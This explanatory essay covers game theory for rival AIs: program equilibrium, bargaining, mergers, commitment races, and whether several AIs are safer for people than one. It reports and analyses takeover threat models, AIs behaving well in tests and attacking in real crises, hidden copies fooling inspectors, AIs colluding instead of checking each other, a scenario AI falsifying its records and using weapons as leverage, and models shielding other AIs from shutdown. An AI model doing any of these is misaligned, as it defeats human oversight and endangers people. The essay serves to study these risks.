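Let the statement be "both FairBots wait". The argument then goes as follows:

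1. Suppose that a proof of the statement exists. Each FairBot will find it, learn that the other will wait, and wait too. The statement will then be true.
2. Step 1 uses only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove it. It can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the statement itself.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and waits.

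The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence that means "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots wait". Suppose it is provable. The system can then also prove that it is provable, and by combining the two it can prove that both FairBots wait. By step 1, they do wait. So if the sentence is provable, both FairBots wait, which is what the sentence means. We have therefore proved the sentence, so both FairBots wait.

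The two FairBots don't need to have the same source code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. Two strangers could therefore cooperate as safely as two copies, if each could prove enough about the other.

FairBot also waits when it faces a program that always waits, though it could gain a point by attacking. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and offer another program, PrudentBot, which waits when it faces itself or FairBot but attacks programs that always wait. If AIs reasoned like PrudentBot, they would attack an unconditionally peaceful AI.

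FairBot may have to search forever for a proof, which no real program can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch extended the theorem to programs that give up after checking every proof up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Nobody has established how high that limit must be in practice, and Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this among the open problems he hopes mathematicians will take up.

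A program could instead run its rival's code to see what it does. Two programs that both do this would simulate each other forever unless they sometimes act without simulating. If each has a 5% chance of waiting without running a simulation, and otherwise copies what its simulated rival does, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The program at the last level always waits, and every level above copies that decision.

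### Trusting programs can end up attacking each other

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show how poorly intuition predicts what such programs will do. They compare two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length:

- DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It is FairBot with a limit on its search.
- CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

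If the limit is high enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. A proof that both DUPOCs will cooperate makes them cooperate, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The same reasoning leads two CUPODs to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, about 95% wrongly expected them to defect.

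CUPOD's behavior also depends on how long a proof it can check. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about that program. If the limit is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. An AI that is peaceful only because it can't predict its rivals could therefore come into conflict with them if it gets better at understanding them.

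Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for its own proof system, and the result was checked by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and the proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the programs must make opposite choices. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. In titotal's game, DUPOC, the suspicious program, would get 51 and CUPOD, the trusting one, would get 10.

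Duclaux and colleagues also showed that the answer to an example Critch and colleagues had labelled easy was wrong. Other matches remain undecided, even between programs a few lines long, because one program would have to prove, within its own limit, that the other's search will fail. The length of such proofs is an open question in logic.

DUPOC also defects against rivals whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if they would cooperate. A cooperative AI would therefore need easily readable code for DUPOC to cooperate with it.

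### What carries over to neural networks?

Today's AIs fail that test badly. Anyone who has a network's weights can read them, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers whether the model plans to attack. Levine notes that even the engineers who build these systems can often follow their thinking only by reading what the models write as they reason. Nobody is close to being able to formally prove how a large model will treat a rival.

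The crude method is easier to apply because two AIs could compare their weights, or short fingerprints computed from them, without understanding what the weights do. Copies could recognize each other this way, but the method has CliqueBot's weakness, since even a little fine-tuning would make the files different.

Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour either. According to Kundu and colleagues, an exact copy of a language-model agent would need the same model stored at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. An AI that shows a rival its weights has shown how it would respond to any instructions, but not which instructions it has. Two copies with the same weights might have different instructions, one to seek peace and the other to appear peaceful until noon and then attack.

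An AI must also prove that the program it shows is the one that is running. It could show a harmless program while a different one makes its decisions, or its developer could change the instructions after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such substitutions can remove all the benefit of transparency. If both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

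The same problem affects testing. If an AI tests its rival in thousands of simulated crises, and the rival can tell them from real ones, it can wait in every simulation and still attack in a real crisis. To trust each other, two AIs would need evidence of what code each was running, and that evidence would have to come from a source neither could tamper with, such as secure hardware or an independent host.

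Perfect knowledge may not be necessary, though. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its rival will cooperate with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.95, two such programs will both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial transparency by giving eight simple programs only a hint about which program they faced. The programs cooperated if they were confident enough that their opponent was one they would cooperate with. When they required 80% confidence and the hint removed 47% of their uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a hint that removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

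These figures apply to eight toy programs and one set of payoffs, so we can't use them to estimate how much two real AIs would need to know. They do suggest that a modest improvement in AIs' ability to read each other could suddenly change how they behave. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger because people may rely on AIs to check one another's work, and AIs that can trust each other can also collude.

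### Language models that read each other's programs

An AI whose weights others can't read could hand its decision to a short program that they can read. This would work only if the AI couldn't overrule the program later. Two strangers with such programs could then have better grounds for trusting each other than two copies with secret instructions.

Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

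Reading programs with 88% accuracy could be enough to make waiting the better choice in titotal's game. If a rival reads an AI's program that accurately and does whatever it expects the AI to do, a program that waits gets about 45 and one that attacks gets about 24. But people wrote the programs in this test to play a game, and did not disguise them to fool a reader. A rival that wanted to look peaceful might be much harder to judge.

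Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Before writing each program, the model could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

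The researchers then simulated what would happen if successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest agents or the deceptive ones could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximized their score always won. Being able to read code therefore made cooperation possible but did not ensure it.

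The programs themselves also relied less on reading after the first stage and mostly responded to what their opponents had done in earlier rounds. This works well in a repeated game but would not help in a takeover attempt that happens only once.

Language models could also judge one another's strategies without formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of those strategies. This is more practical than searching for proofs, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't be exploited.

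### The Darwin Game

In October 2020, members of the forum LessWrong held the Darwin Game, a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. In each turn, two programs each chose a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Two cooperative programs would therefore take turns choosing 3 and 2. Programs that scored well made up a larger share of the population in the next round.

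Eight of the 54 programs belonged to a coalition. A player called Vanilla_cabs had written a shared template, which each member could extend with their own code. The programs recognized one another by the shared part and cooperated perfectly. They used differences in their members' own code to decide which would take the 3 first, which solved the problem that identical players have when they need to do different things. The template controlled how every member played until round 90, by which point the coalition expected all the outsiders to be gone. After that, each program could play any strategy.

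The template's recognition test compared programs line by line, but it treated one obscure character as a line break although the Python language did not. A player called Multicore put that character inside a comment, a part of the text that Python ignores. The test then matched the required code, but Python ran something else, so Multicore's program could pass as a member without following the template.

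In the first published results, the coalition grew from about 15% of the population to more than half by round 10, and Multicore's impostor did slightly better than the average member. The organiser later withdrew those results because of an error in the run, so they are poor evidence of how strong the coalition was. The recognition test was flawed regardless of the scores, and two AIs would face the same problem if they tried to prove what code they were running.

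Running a rival's code to predict its moves was also risky. One player wrote a program that checked whether its opponent was simulating it and, if so, tried to make that opponent choose 0 every turn. Three people asked the organiser what would happen if a program crashed the game while simulating a rival, and fear of disqualification seems to have discouraged some players from using simulation. At least two used it anyway, and one of them, Multicore, found a safe way to do so. An AI that ran a copy of its rival to predict the rival's behaviour could face a similar attack.

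The tournament was based on an earlier one in which a group of players agreed outside the game to cooperate. Their programs beat everyone else's, but then the members that broke the agreement beat both the outsiders and the members that had kept it. The 2020 template made betrayal easier to detect before round 90, but this only postponed the fight between members. titotal's two AIs would face a similar problem if they waited together, since they would still have to fight each other after defeating humanity.

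## Would rival AIs fight, bargain or merge?

Two AIs that had defeated humanity together could divide what they had won instead of fighting over it. War destroys some of what both sides want, so there is always some settlement that would have left both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers this the central puzzle about war and asks why rational states don't agree on such a settlement before fighting.

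In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the full $100. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to going to war.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let side A win with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B. Both prefer peace to war if A's share is between

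*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

The width of this range is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The deal can be one-sided. If A has a 90% chance of winning in the $100 example, fighting is worth −$10 to B, so B would do better to surrender everything.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A side that dislikes risk will accept less, which widens the range. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton mentions AIs that would narrow the range, such as those that enjoy risk or want to harm their rivals. Training could produce such spite if it rewarded AIs for doing better than their opponents, because an AI can improve its relative score by hurting others.

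### Why rational rivals might still fight

The two sides may disagree about their chances. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate, so a disagreement means at least one side knows something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, unless they have a motive to lie.

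Rivals may fight when one doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. B is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and A doesn't know which. War is then worth $60 to a strong B and nothing to a weak one. If A offers $61, B will accept either way, and A keeps $39. If A offers $1, a weak B will accept and A keeps $99, but a strong B will fight, and that war is worth nothing to A. The low offer is better for A if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above about 39%. At 50%, A makes the low offer and ends up at war whenever B is strong. A strong B could tell A that it is strong, but A couldn't rely on this, because a weak B would make the same claim to get the $61.

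Proving an advantage can also weaken it. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's software can't demonstrate the flaw without helping the rival fix it. Fearon makes the same point about states, which may lose their advantage if they explain how they plan to win.

Rivals may also fight because a prize is hard to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others because the parties can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But Clifton points out that the loser of a lottery has no reason to accept the result without some prior commitment. Sharing an indivisible prize fairly therefore requires a way to make promises binding.

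Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings don't help because a dead man can't retaliate.

A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem in the $100 example. Suppose the side that attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side then needs at least $45 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, so the only possible deals give each side between $45 and $55. At 75%, each side needs at least $55, so no deal can hold without enforcement. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large between states. They might be larger between AIs if one cyberattack could disable a rival completely.

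### An older AI facing a stronger successor

A commitment problem can also arise because one side is growing stronger. Suppose an older AI and its successor share a resource that yields 1 unit in each of ten periods. War costs each side 0.2 units once, and the winner takes everything from then on. The older AI would win with probability 0.6 if it fought now, but only 0.1 once the first period is over. Fighting now is worth

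older AI: 10 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 5.8

successor: 10 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.8

These add up to 9.6, so war wastes 0.4 units. If they instead split the units peacefully, with 6 for the older AI and 4 for the successor, each would be 0.2 units better off.

But the older AI can take at most 1 unit in the first period, so the successor would have to give it 5 of the remaining 9. By then, the successor could get 9 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 7.9 units by fighting. The successor won't settle for less, which leaves at most 1.1 for the older AI. Peace would therefore give the older AI at most 2.1 units, so it fights.

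Neither AI has lied or misjudged the other's strength. The successor might sincerely want to promise 5 units, but both AIs know it would have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's version of the problem, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

Several changes could prevent this war:

- War could be more destructive. With the other numbers unchanged, it would have to cost each side more than about 2 units, a fifth of everything at stake.
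- The balance of power could change more slowly. If the older AI's chance of winning fell by five percentage points each period, it would still be 55% after the first period. Fighting then would be worth 3.85 to the successor, so peace could be worth up to 6.15 to the older AI.
- The successor could give up some of its strength, perhaps by handing over computing power. It would have to leave the older AI with at least a 52% chance of winning. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes "compensated" one another for gains in territory in a similar way.

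A slow takeoff could therefore make peace easier, but only if new versions are not much stronger than the ones they replace. Goldstein sees the same danger in relations between AIs and people, and proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The example also works only if the older AI has someone to bargain with. If its successor is still in training, only the developer can make an offer, and the developer may not know there is a dispute.

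Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to face both private information and commitment problems, but their argument is mostly about commitment. They write that a laggard has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. If the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises over time, any resources it extracts from the laggard make a later attack more attractive.

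This is a good objection to a single payment, because the leader could accept the payment and then attack anyway. It is weaker if the laggard offers something that war would destroy. Suppose a leader could get 5.8 units by attacking, or 0.7 units a period for ten periods by trading with its rival. The trade is worth 7 units, so the leader does better to keep the peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade could have this effect. They also claim that AIs with a built-in drive to keep their bargains would not maximize expected utility. But an AI could count keeping its word among its goals and still maximize expected utility.

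### Merging into a joint successor

AIs may be able to bind themselves in a way that governments can't, by changing what they want. *values handshakes* quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war 60% of the time. Each could replace its own program with an agreed successor that aims for 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

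Merging lets the two AIs avoid the losses of war and the risk that the winner ends up too weak to resist a third party. It can also be better than dividing territory. Suppose one region could produce 100 paperclips or 20 thumbtacks, and another 20 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If the AI that wants paperclips gets 60% of each region and the AI that wants thumbtacks gets 40%, they make 72 paperclips and 48 thumbtacks. A joint successor could use the first region only for paperclips and the second only for thumbtacks, making 100 of each. Separate AIs could get the same result by trading, but they would have to keep negotiating and checking that the other had delivered.

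Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs choosing between trading and merging to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that people inside the company serve its interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because a joint successor built to pursue the agreed goal would have no private interests to protect.

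"A weighted mixture of goals" needs a careful definition, however. Suppose every machine can make either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the successor values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4. It will make only paperclips, because each one is worth more. The thumbtack AI would get nothing from such a merger. The mixture works if each additional item matters less than the one before. For example, if *x* is the share of machines that make paperclips and the successor maximizes

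0.6 × log(*x*) + 0.4 × log(1 − *x*)

it will choose *x* = 0.6. The parties could also write the 60–40 division of output directly into the successor's goal.

A merger could solve the older AI's problem if it happened before the balance of power changed. A joint successor that gave the older AI's goal 6 of the 10 units would have no reason to take them back later, because it would want both goals to succeed. Copies that already share an impersonal goal have less need to merge, but they may still have to prove that their goals match.

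In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later questioned the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, since AIs that can merge easily may not need those laws. Dai added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which could leave the more controllable AI at a disadvantage.

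### What could go wrong with a merger?

To merge, each AI has to know what the other actually wants and what their joint successor will do. This is at least as hard as the proofs needed for program equilibrium. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that AIs trained by current methods would be transparent enough, even to much more capable AIs. After years of work, researchers still did not understand well how even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* function together.

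Superhuman AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. But Leskelä notes that an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before an inspection. It might, for instance, hide a copy of itself that keeps its old goal, then merge openly and sincerely. The other AI would have given up its independence, while the hidden copy could keep competing.

Rivals could pool their resources to build a much larger AI that would judge whether each was telling the truth, but this arbitrator might use more resources than peace would save. In the example of the older AI and its successor, peace saves only 0.4 units, so an arbitrator that used 0.5 would not be worth building. Leskelä also suggests relying on existing trust. If A and C can't read each other but both trust B, perhaps because A shares some components with B and C has worked with B before, B can vouch for each to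 the other.

The AIs must also agree on how strong each one is, since that determines the weights. Suppose the paperclip AI puts its chance of winning a war at 70%, the thumbtack AI puts its own at 50%, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting. They will demand at least 65% and 45%, which add up to 110%, so no split can satisfy both. A deal is possible only if their estimates exceed 100% by less than their combined losses from war.

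Clifton describes a way to share private information more safely. The AIs make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and allow them to report only what the bargain requires. An AI could then prove that it had a 70% chance of winning without revealing the weapon that gave it the advantage. This requires a secure place for the inspection and some way to stop the copies from passing on anything else.

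Basing the weights on strength also gives each AI a reason to arm itself before the talks. If weapons worth 3% of the prize would raise an AI's share by 10 percentage points, it will want to build them, and so will its rival. Both may then use up those resources without changing their shares. They could avoid this waste by basing the weights on the weapons each *could* build, but that would give them something else to disagree about.

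One AI could also betray the other during the merger. If one hands over its machines first, the other can keep them and cancel the deal. Two AIs with 100 data centres each could take turns transferring one at a time, so that neither could gain more than one by cheating. This fails if a small difference in strength is enough to win a war. A neutral host could hold everything until both had finished, but both would have to trust the host.

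Some goals are hard to combine. For example, one AI might want people kept alive forever and another might want them gone. Indexical goals, which refer to the AI that holds them, are also hard to combine. If two copies each have the goal "that I rule", a joint successor that ruled would satisfy neither, unless they regarded it as a continuation of themselves. They could draw lots, but the loser would have to accept defeat, and an AI that could make itself do that would already have solved the commitment problem.

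Clifton warns that even if advanced AIs could overcome all these obstacles, early ones might not. They might be able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor. An AI that spent months making itself transparent might also fall behind a rival that spent that time on weapons. Merging is therefore least likely to be possible early in a multipolar takeoff, when an AI that expects to be overtaken has the most reason to attack.

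### Unification by treaty

Rivals could agree on rules without merging, which Bostrom discusses as unification by treaty. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of his chapter on multipolar outcomes, a treaty could prevent wars and arms races and let the parties settle space together. Bostrom also thought that a multipolar world might later go through a second technological transition large enough to give one power a decisive strategic advantage.

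The prospect of a second transition gives rivals a reason to sign a treaty early, while none of them knows who the transition will benefit. Two equally strong AIs might each prefer a guaranteed half of the future to a 50% chance of all of it. Tomasik argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for a winner-takes-all prize. But once the transition comes, the AI that benefits has the same reason to break the treaty as the successor in the earlier example, so the treaty must include a way to stop even its strongest member.

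An enforcement body with that much power would make the world a singleton, even if the members kept their own goals. A multipolar takeoff could then have a unipolar outcome without a war. In his essay on singletons, Bostrom warns that some would be inefficient because of extra bureaucracy, and that creating one by force could be costly and dangerous if its opponents were powerful. A voluntary treaty would avoid the dangers of using force, but the resulting singleton could still be inefficient.

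Rivals that can't agree on a full treaty might still agree to limit a war. Goldstein argues that such limits depend on focal points, obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a border or a ban on attacking cities. He expects AIs and people to have trouble finding them, because AIs may have no cities or territory of their own. Two AIs might find them more easily, especially if they are copies of each other. Anthropic's copies often settled on the same name or project without discussing it, so they might also think of the same limits.

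### Races to commit first

The power to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that AIs will rush to bind themselves before their rivals do.

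Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units and each can commit to demanding 70. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither does, they get 50 each. If both do, they fight, and each ends up with 10. An AI that thinks its rival will commit with probability *q* can expect

committing: 70(1 − *q*) + 10*q*

staying flexible: 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q*

Committing is better for an AI if *q*, the probability it assigns to the other AI committing, is below 50%. If this is true for both AIs, both will commit and war is certain.

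This can happen even if the AIs aren't greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

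These standards can give quite different results. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 machines, and the first always wants more while the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each AI has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 117 machines, and each believes it is resisting an unfair demand.

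Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent AIs that foresee this may commit before they know enough to choose well, because each gains by committing before its rivals do. People rarely get locked into such fights, but an AI might be able to rewrite its own motives, which people can't do. He was not certain that the problem was serious.

Leskelä suggests that threats will be harder to commit to than cooperation. Two AIs that want a treaty will both help to verify it, but the target of a threat has no reason to help and may refuse to examine the proof that the threat is real. Simple automatic weapons are an exception, because a rival can understand them without much inspection.

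Even with better verification, AIs may make incompatible commitments, because each may commit before learning what the other has committed to. Clifton suggests adding a fallback, such as a rule that if two commitments conflict, the AIs will try another round of bargaining before they fight. But if the fallback makes conflicting commitments less harmful, the AIs may demand more in the first place.

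*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution in April 2025, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument that AIs could avoid commitment races by not simulating each other until they had committed. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster if both AIs adopted it.

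## Is a world of rival AIs safer for people than a world with one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one, even though the AIs could make bargains that exclude people or fight wars that kill them. In their main example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is about a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them should be aligned and could act on people's behalf. Even if most AIs are misaligned, people might have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

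### Would one aligned AI among ten be enough?

If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That is far better than the 10% chance with a single AI, but it helps only if one aligned AI can protect people from nine others. If people need more than one aligned AI, the chance of having enough falls quickly.

| Aligned AIs that people need | Chance of having them among ten |
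|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

So ten AIs are safer than one if two aligned AIs are enough, and more dangerous if it takes three.

Better alignment can make one AI safer than many. Suppose each AI independently has a 90% chance of being aligned. With ten AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned. If a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that the other nine couldn't stop, people would have a 35% chance of avoiding that danger, compared with 90% if there were only one AI.

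Much therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals and sociopaths, whom a society can contain if most of its members cooperate and defending is about as easy as attacking. If attacking is much easier, one rogue AI might do immense damage or take over. The comparison fits a world where most AIs are aligned, but not Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, in which nine out of ten are misaligned.

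An aligned AI might have to be stronger than a misaligned rival to compete with it equally, even though being aligned has some advantages. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the US government orders two AIs, the misaligned Agent-4 and the aligned Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 can tell the truth instead of having to keep a false story consistent, as Agent-4 does, and it can expect people's support once they know which AI to trust. But Agent-4 alters its own records before the tests and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. Agent-4 can also break laws without asking anyone, while Elara-3 loses time by deferring to people on important decisions.

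### Do ten AIs amount to ten chances?

The 65% figure assumes that the ten AIs turn out aligned or misaligned independently. Ten copies that share their values have the same 10% chance as one AI, because either all of them are aligned or none is. The chance therefore depends on the number of independent sets of values, not the number of AIs running. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He counted this as "basically 10 minds" that would get to decide almost everything.

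Even ten chances may be an overestimate. If all the models from one company share their values, five companies provide five chances, and the probability of at least one aligned AI is 41%. With two companies, it is 19%.

AIs from different companies could also fail together. The 10% might mean that an alignment method works on one AI in ten, with each AI having an independent chance of being aligned. Or it might mean that people are 90% sure the method doesn't work at all. In that case, if every company uses the method, ten AIs are no safer than one, even if they share no weights. Someone who thought these two readings equally likely would put the chance that at least one of the ten is aligned at about 38%.

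Hubinger expects AIs to all be aligned to about the same degree because he thinks similar training gives them similar alignment, a disputed claim. If he is right, people and aligned AIs would rarely face a coalition of misaligned ones, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example would be much less persuasive. The alignment of the first advanced AI would also be critical, because later AIs would resemble it.

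Similarity between AIs can sometimes help people. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, ten copies of one AI are all aligned 90% of the time, but ten independent AIs are all aligned only 35% of the time. When the other AIs share the first one's values, the outcome for people depends more on whether those values are good.

Millidge argues for many AIs because they would give developers several attempts at alignment. If an AI takes over, developers can't try again, but if no AI can take over, they can study what went wrong with the first and do better with the second and third. He doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error with earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. This is a good reason to want gradual progress, but a single careful developer could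 also learn from a series of weak models. Millidge's argument also assumes that a misaligned AI's faults will become visible while people can still correct them.

### Would AIs restrain one another or combine against people?

Rival AIs have reasons to keep each other in check. titotal notes that when an AI that depends on people's trust reports another AI, it earns more trust and has one fewer competitor. Millidge expects AIs to form alliances against whichever is ahead, as players do in strategy games such as *Civilization*, because they know that a lead tends to grow. The leading AI might be able to defeat any one rival but not several at once, and he thinks such a balance could last a long time.

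A balance among AIs protects people only if the AIs need them. Suppose that any side with more than half of the total strength wins. If two AIs have 45% each and people have 10%, neither AI can beat the other without people's help. If three AIs have 30% each and people have 10%, any two AIs can win together without people. Adding an AI can therefore make people less useful as allies, even if people are no weaker.

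People's share of the total population and resources would also shrink as AIs multiplied. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than humans could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in both. It compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

AIs might also settle their differences without involving people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI takeover, argued in 2022 that having many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not save humanity, partly because they could cooperate well enough to act as one. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario illustrates this view. Agent-4 and its ally Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%, but they have gained access to many countries' weapons. They tell Elara-3 that they will use these weapons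 if they have to, and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, while Elara-3 will manage the other 25% for the United States and its allies. They design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Apart from a few senior American officials, people know only about a public treaty on AI arms control.

Fearon's bargaining range shows how one-sided this deal is. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 still have a 10% chance of winning a war, they can get 75% of the prize only if the war would be as bad for the other side as losing at least 65% of it. The scenario makes this plausible by giving Elara-3 a strong aversion to death and destruction and the same dislike of risk as the people it represents. The threat therefore works because Elara-3 cares about people. People still keep Earth and a quarter of space, which is much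 better than they could expect from a lone AI with Agent-4's goals.

Today's models provide mixed evidence about whether AIs would work together. Song's team found that models protected other AIs from shutdown, and Anthropic's copies fixed prices at their customers' expense. But the blogger Goedecke concludes that language models don't cooperate with other instances by default, because a model that helped another had first worked out how helping would benefit its own task. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to cooperate if it is developed in the usual way, which treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once developers deploy an AI, the world changes in response, and what the AI learned no longer fits.

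AIs that can't cooperate are less likely to conspire but more likely to fight. Goedecke expects AIs that bargain for their own interests to compete in ways that leave everyone worse off. If AIs have no interests of their own, he thinks the people who write their instructions remain in control but can fall into the same kind of competition.

### What would constant competition do to people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of long wars between AIs. A lone AI poses a single large risk, because it is either aligned or not, while a world of rivals may add a smaller risk every year. Suppose people have a 10% chance of surviving a lone AI and a 65% chance of surviving the arrival of ten, but war among the ten then has a 1% chance of wiping people out each year. Their overall chance of survival with ten AIs stays above 10% for about 186 years.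 If the yearly risk is 5%, that falls to 36 years. A lasting peace among the AIs would remove most of this disadvantage, provided its terms didn't exclude people.

Peaceful competition could also be harmful. Millidge worries that AIs spending resources on people will fall behind AIs that spend everything on growth. Suppose two AIs start out equally strong, and each could double its strength every year by reinvesting all its income. One of them spends a tenth of its income on people, so it grows by 90% a year. It will have 37% of their combined strength after 10 years, 18% after 30 and 7% after 50. An aligned AI could avoid this by growing as fast as possible first and helping people later, but people might not survive the wait. Millidge also thinks that AIs could gradually change their values as they learn from one another, and that almost any random change would move them away from human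 values.

AI Futures Project expects a close race between developers to leave them with less computing power for alignment. It also expects them to release strong models sooner to raise money, which would make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do. In the scenario, a model from one of the competing companies contributes to four deaths in a hospital, and the outcry makes the government more ready to act when evidence against Agent-4 leaks. AI Futures Project is unsure whether a greater variety of AIs would help people overall, because variety makes both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely to exist.

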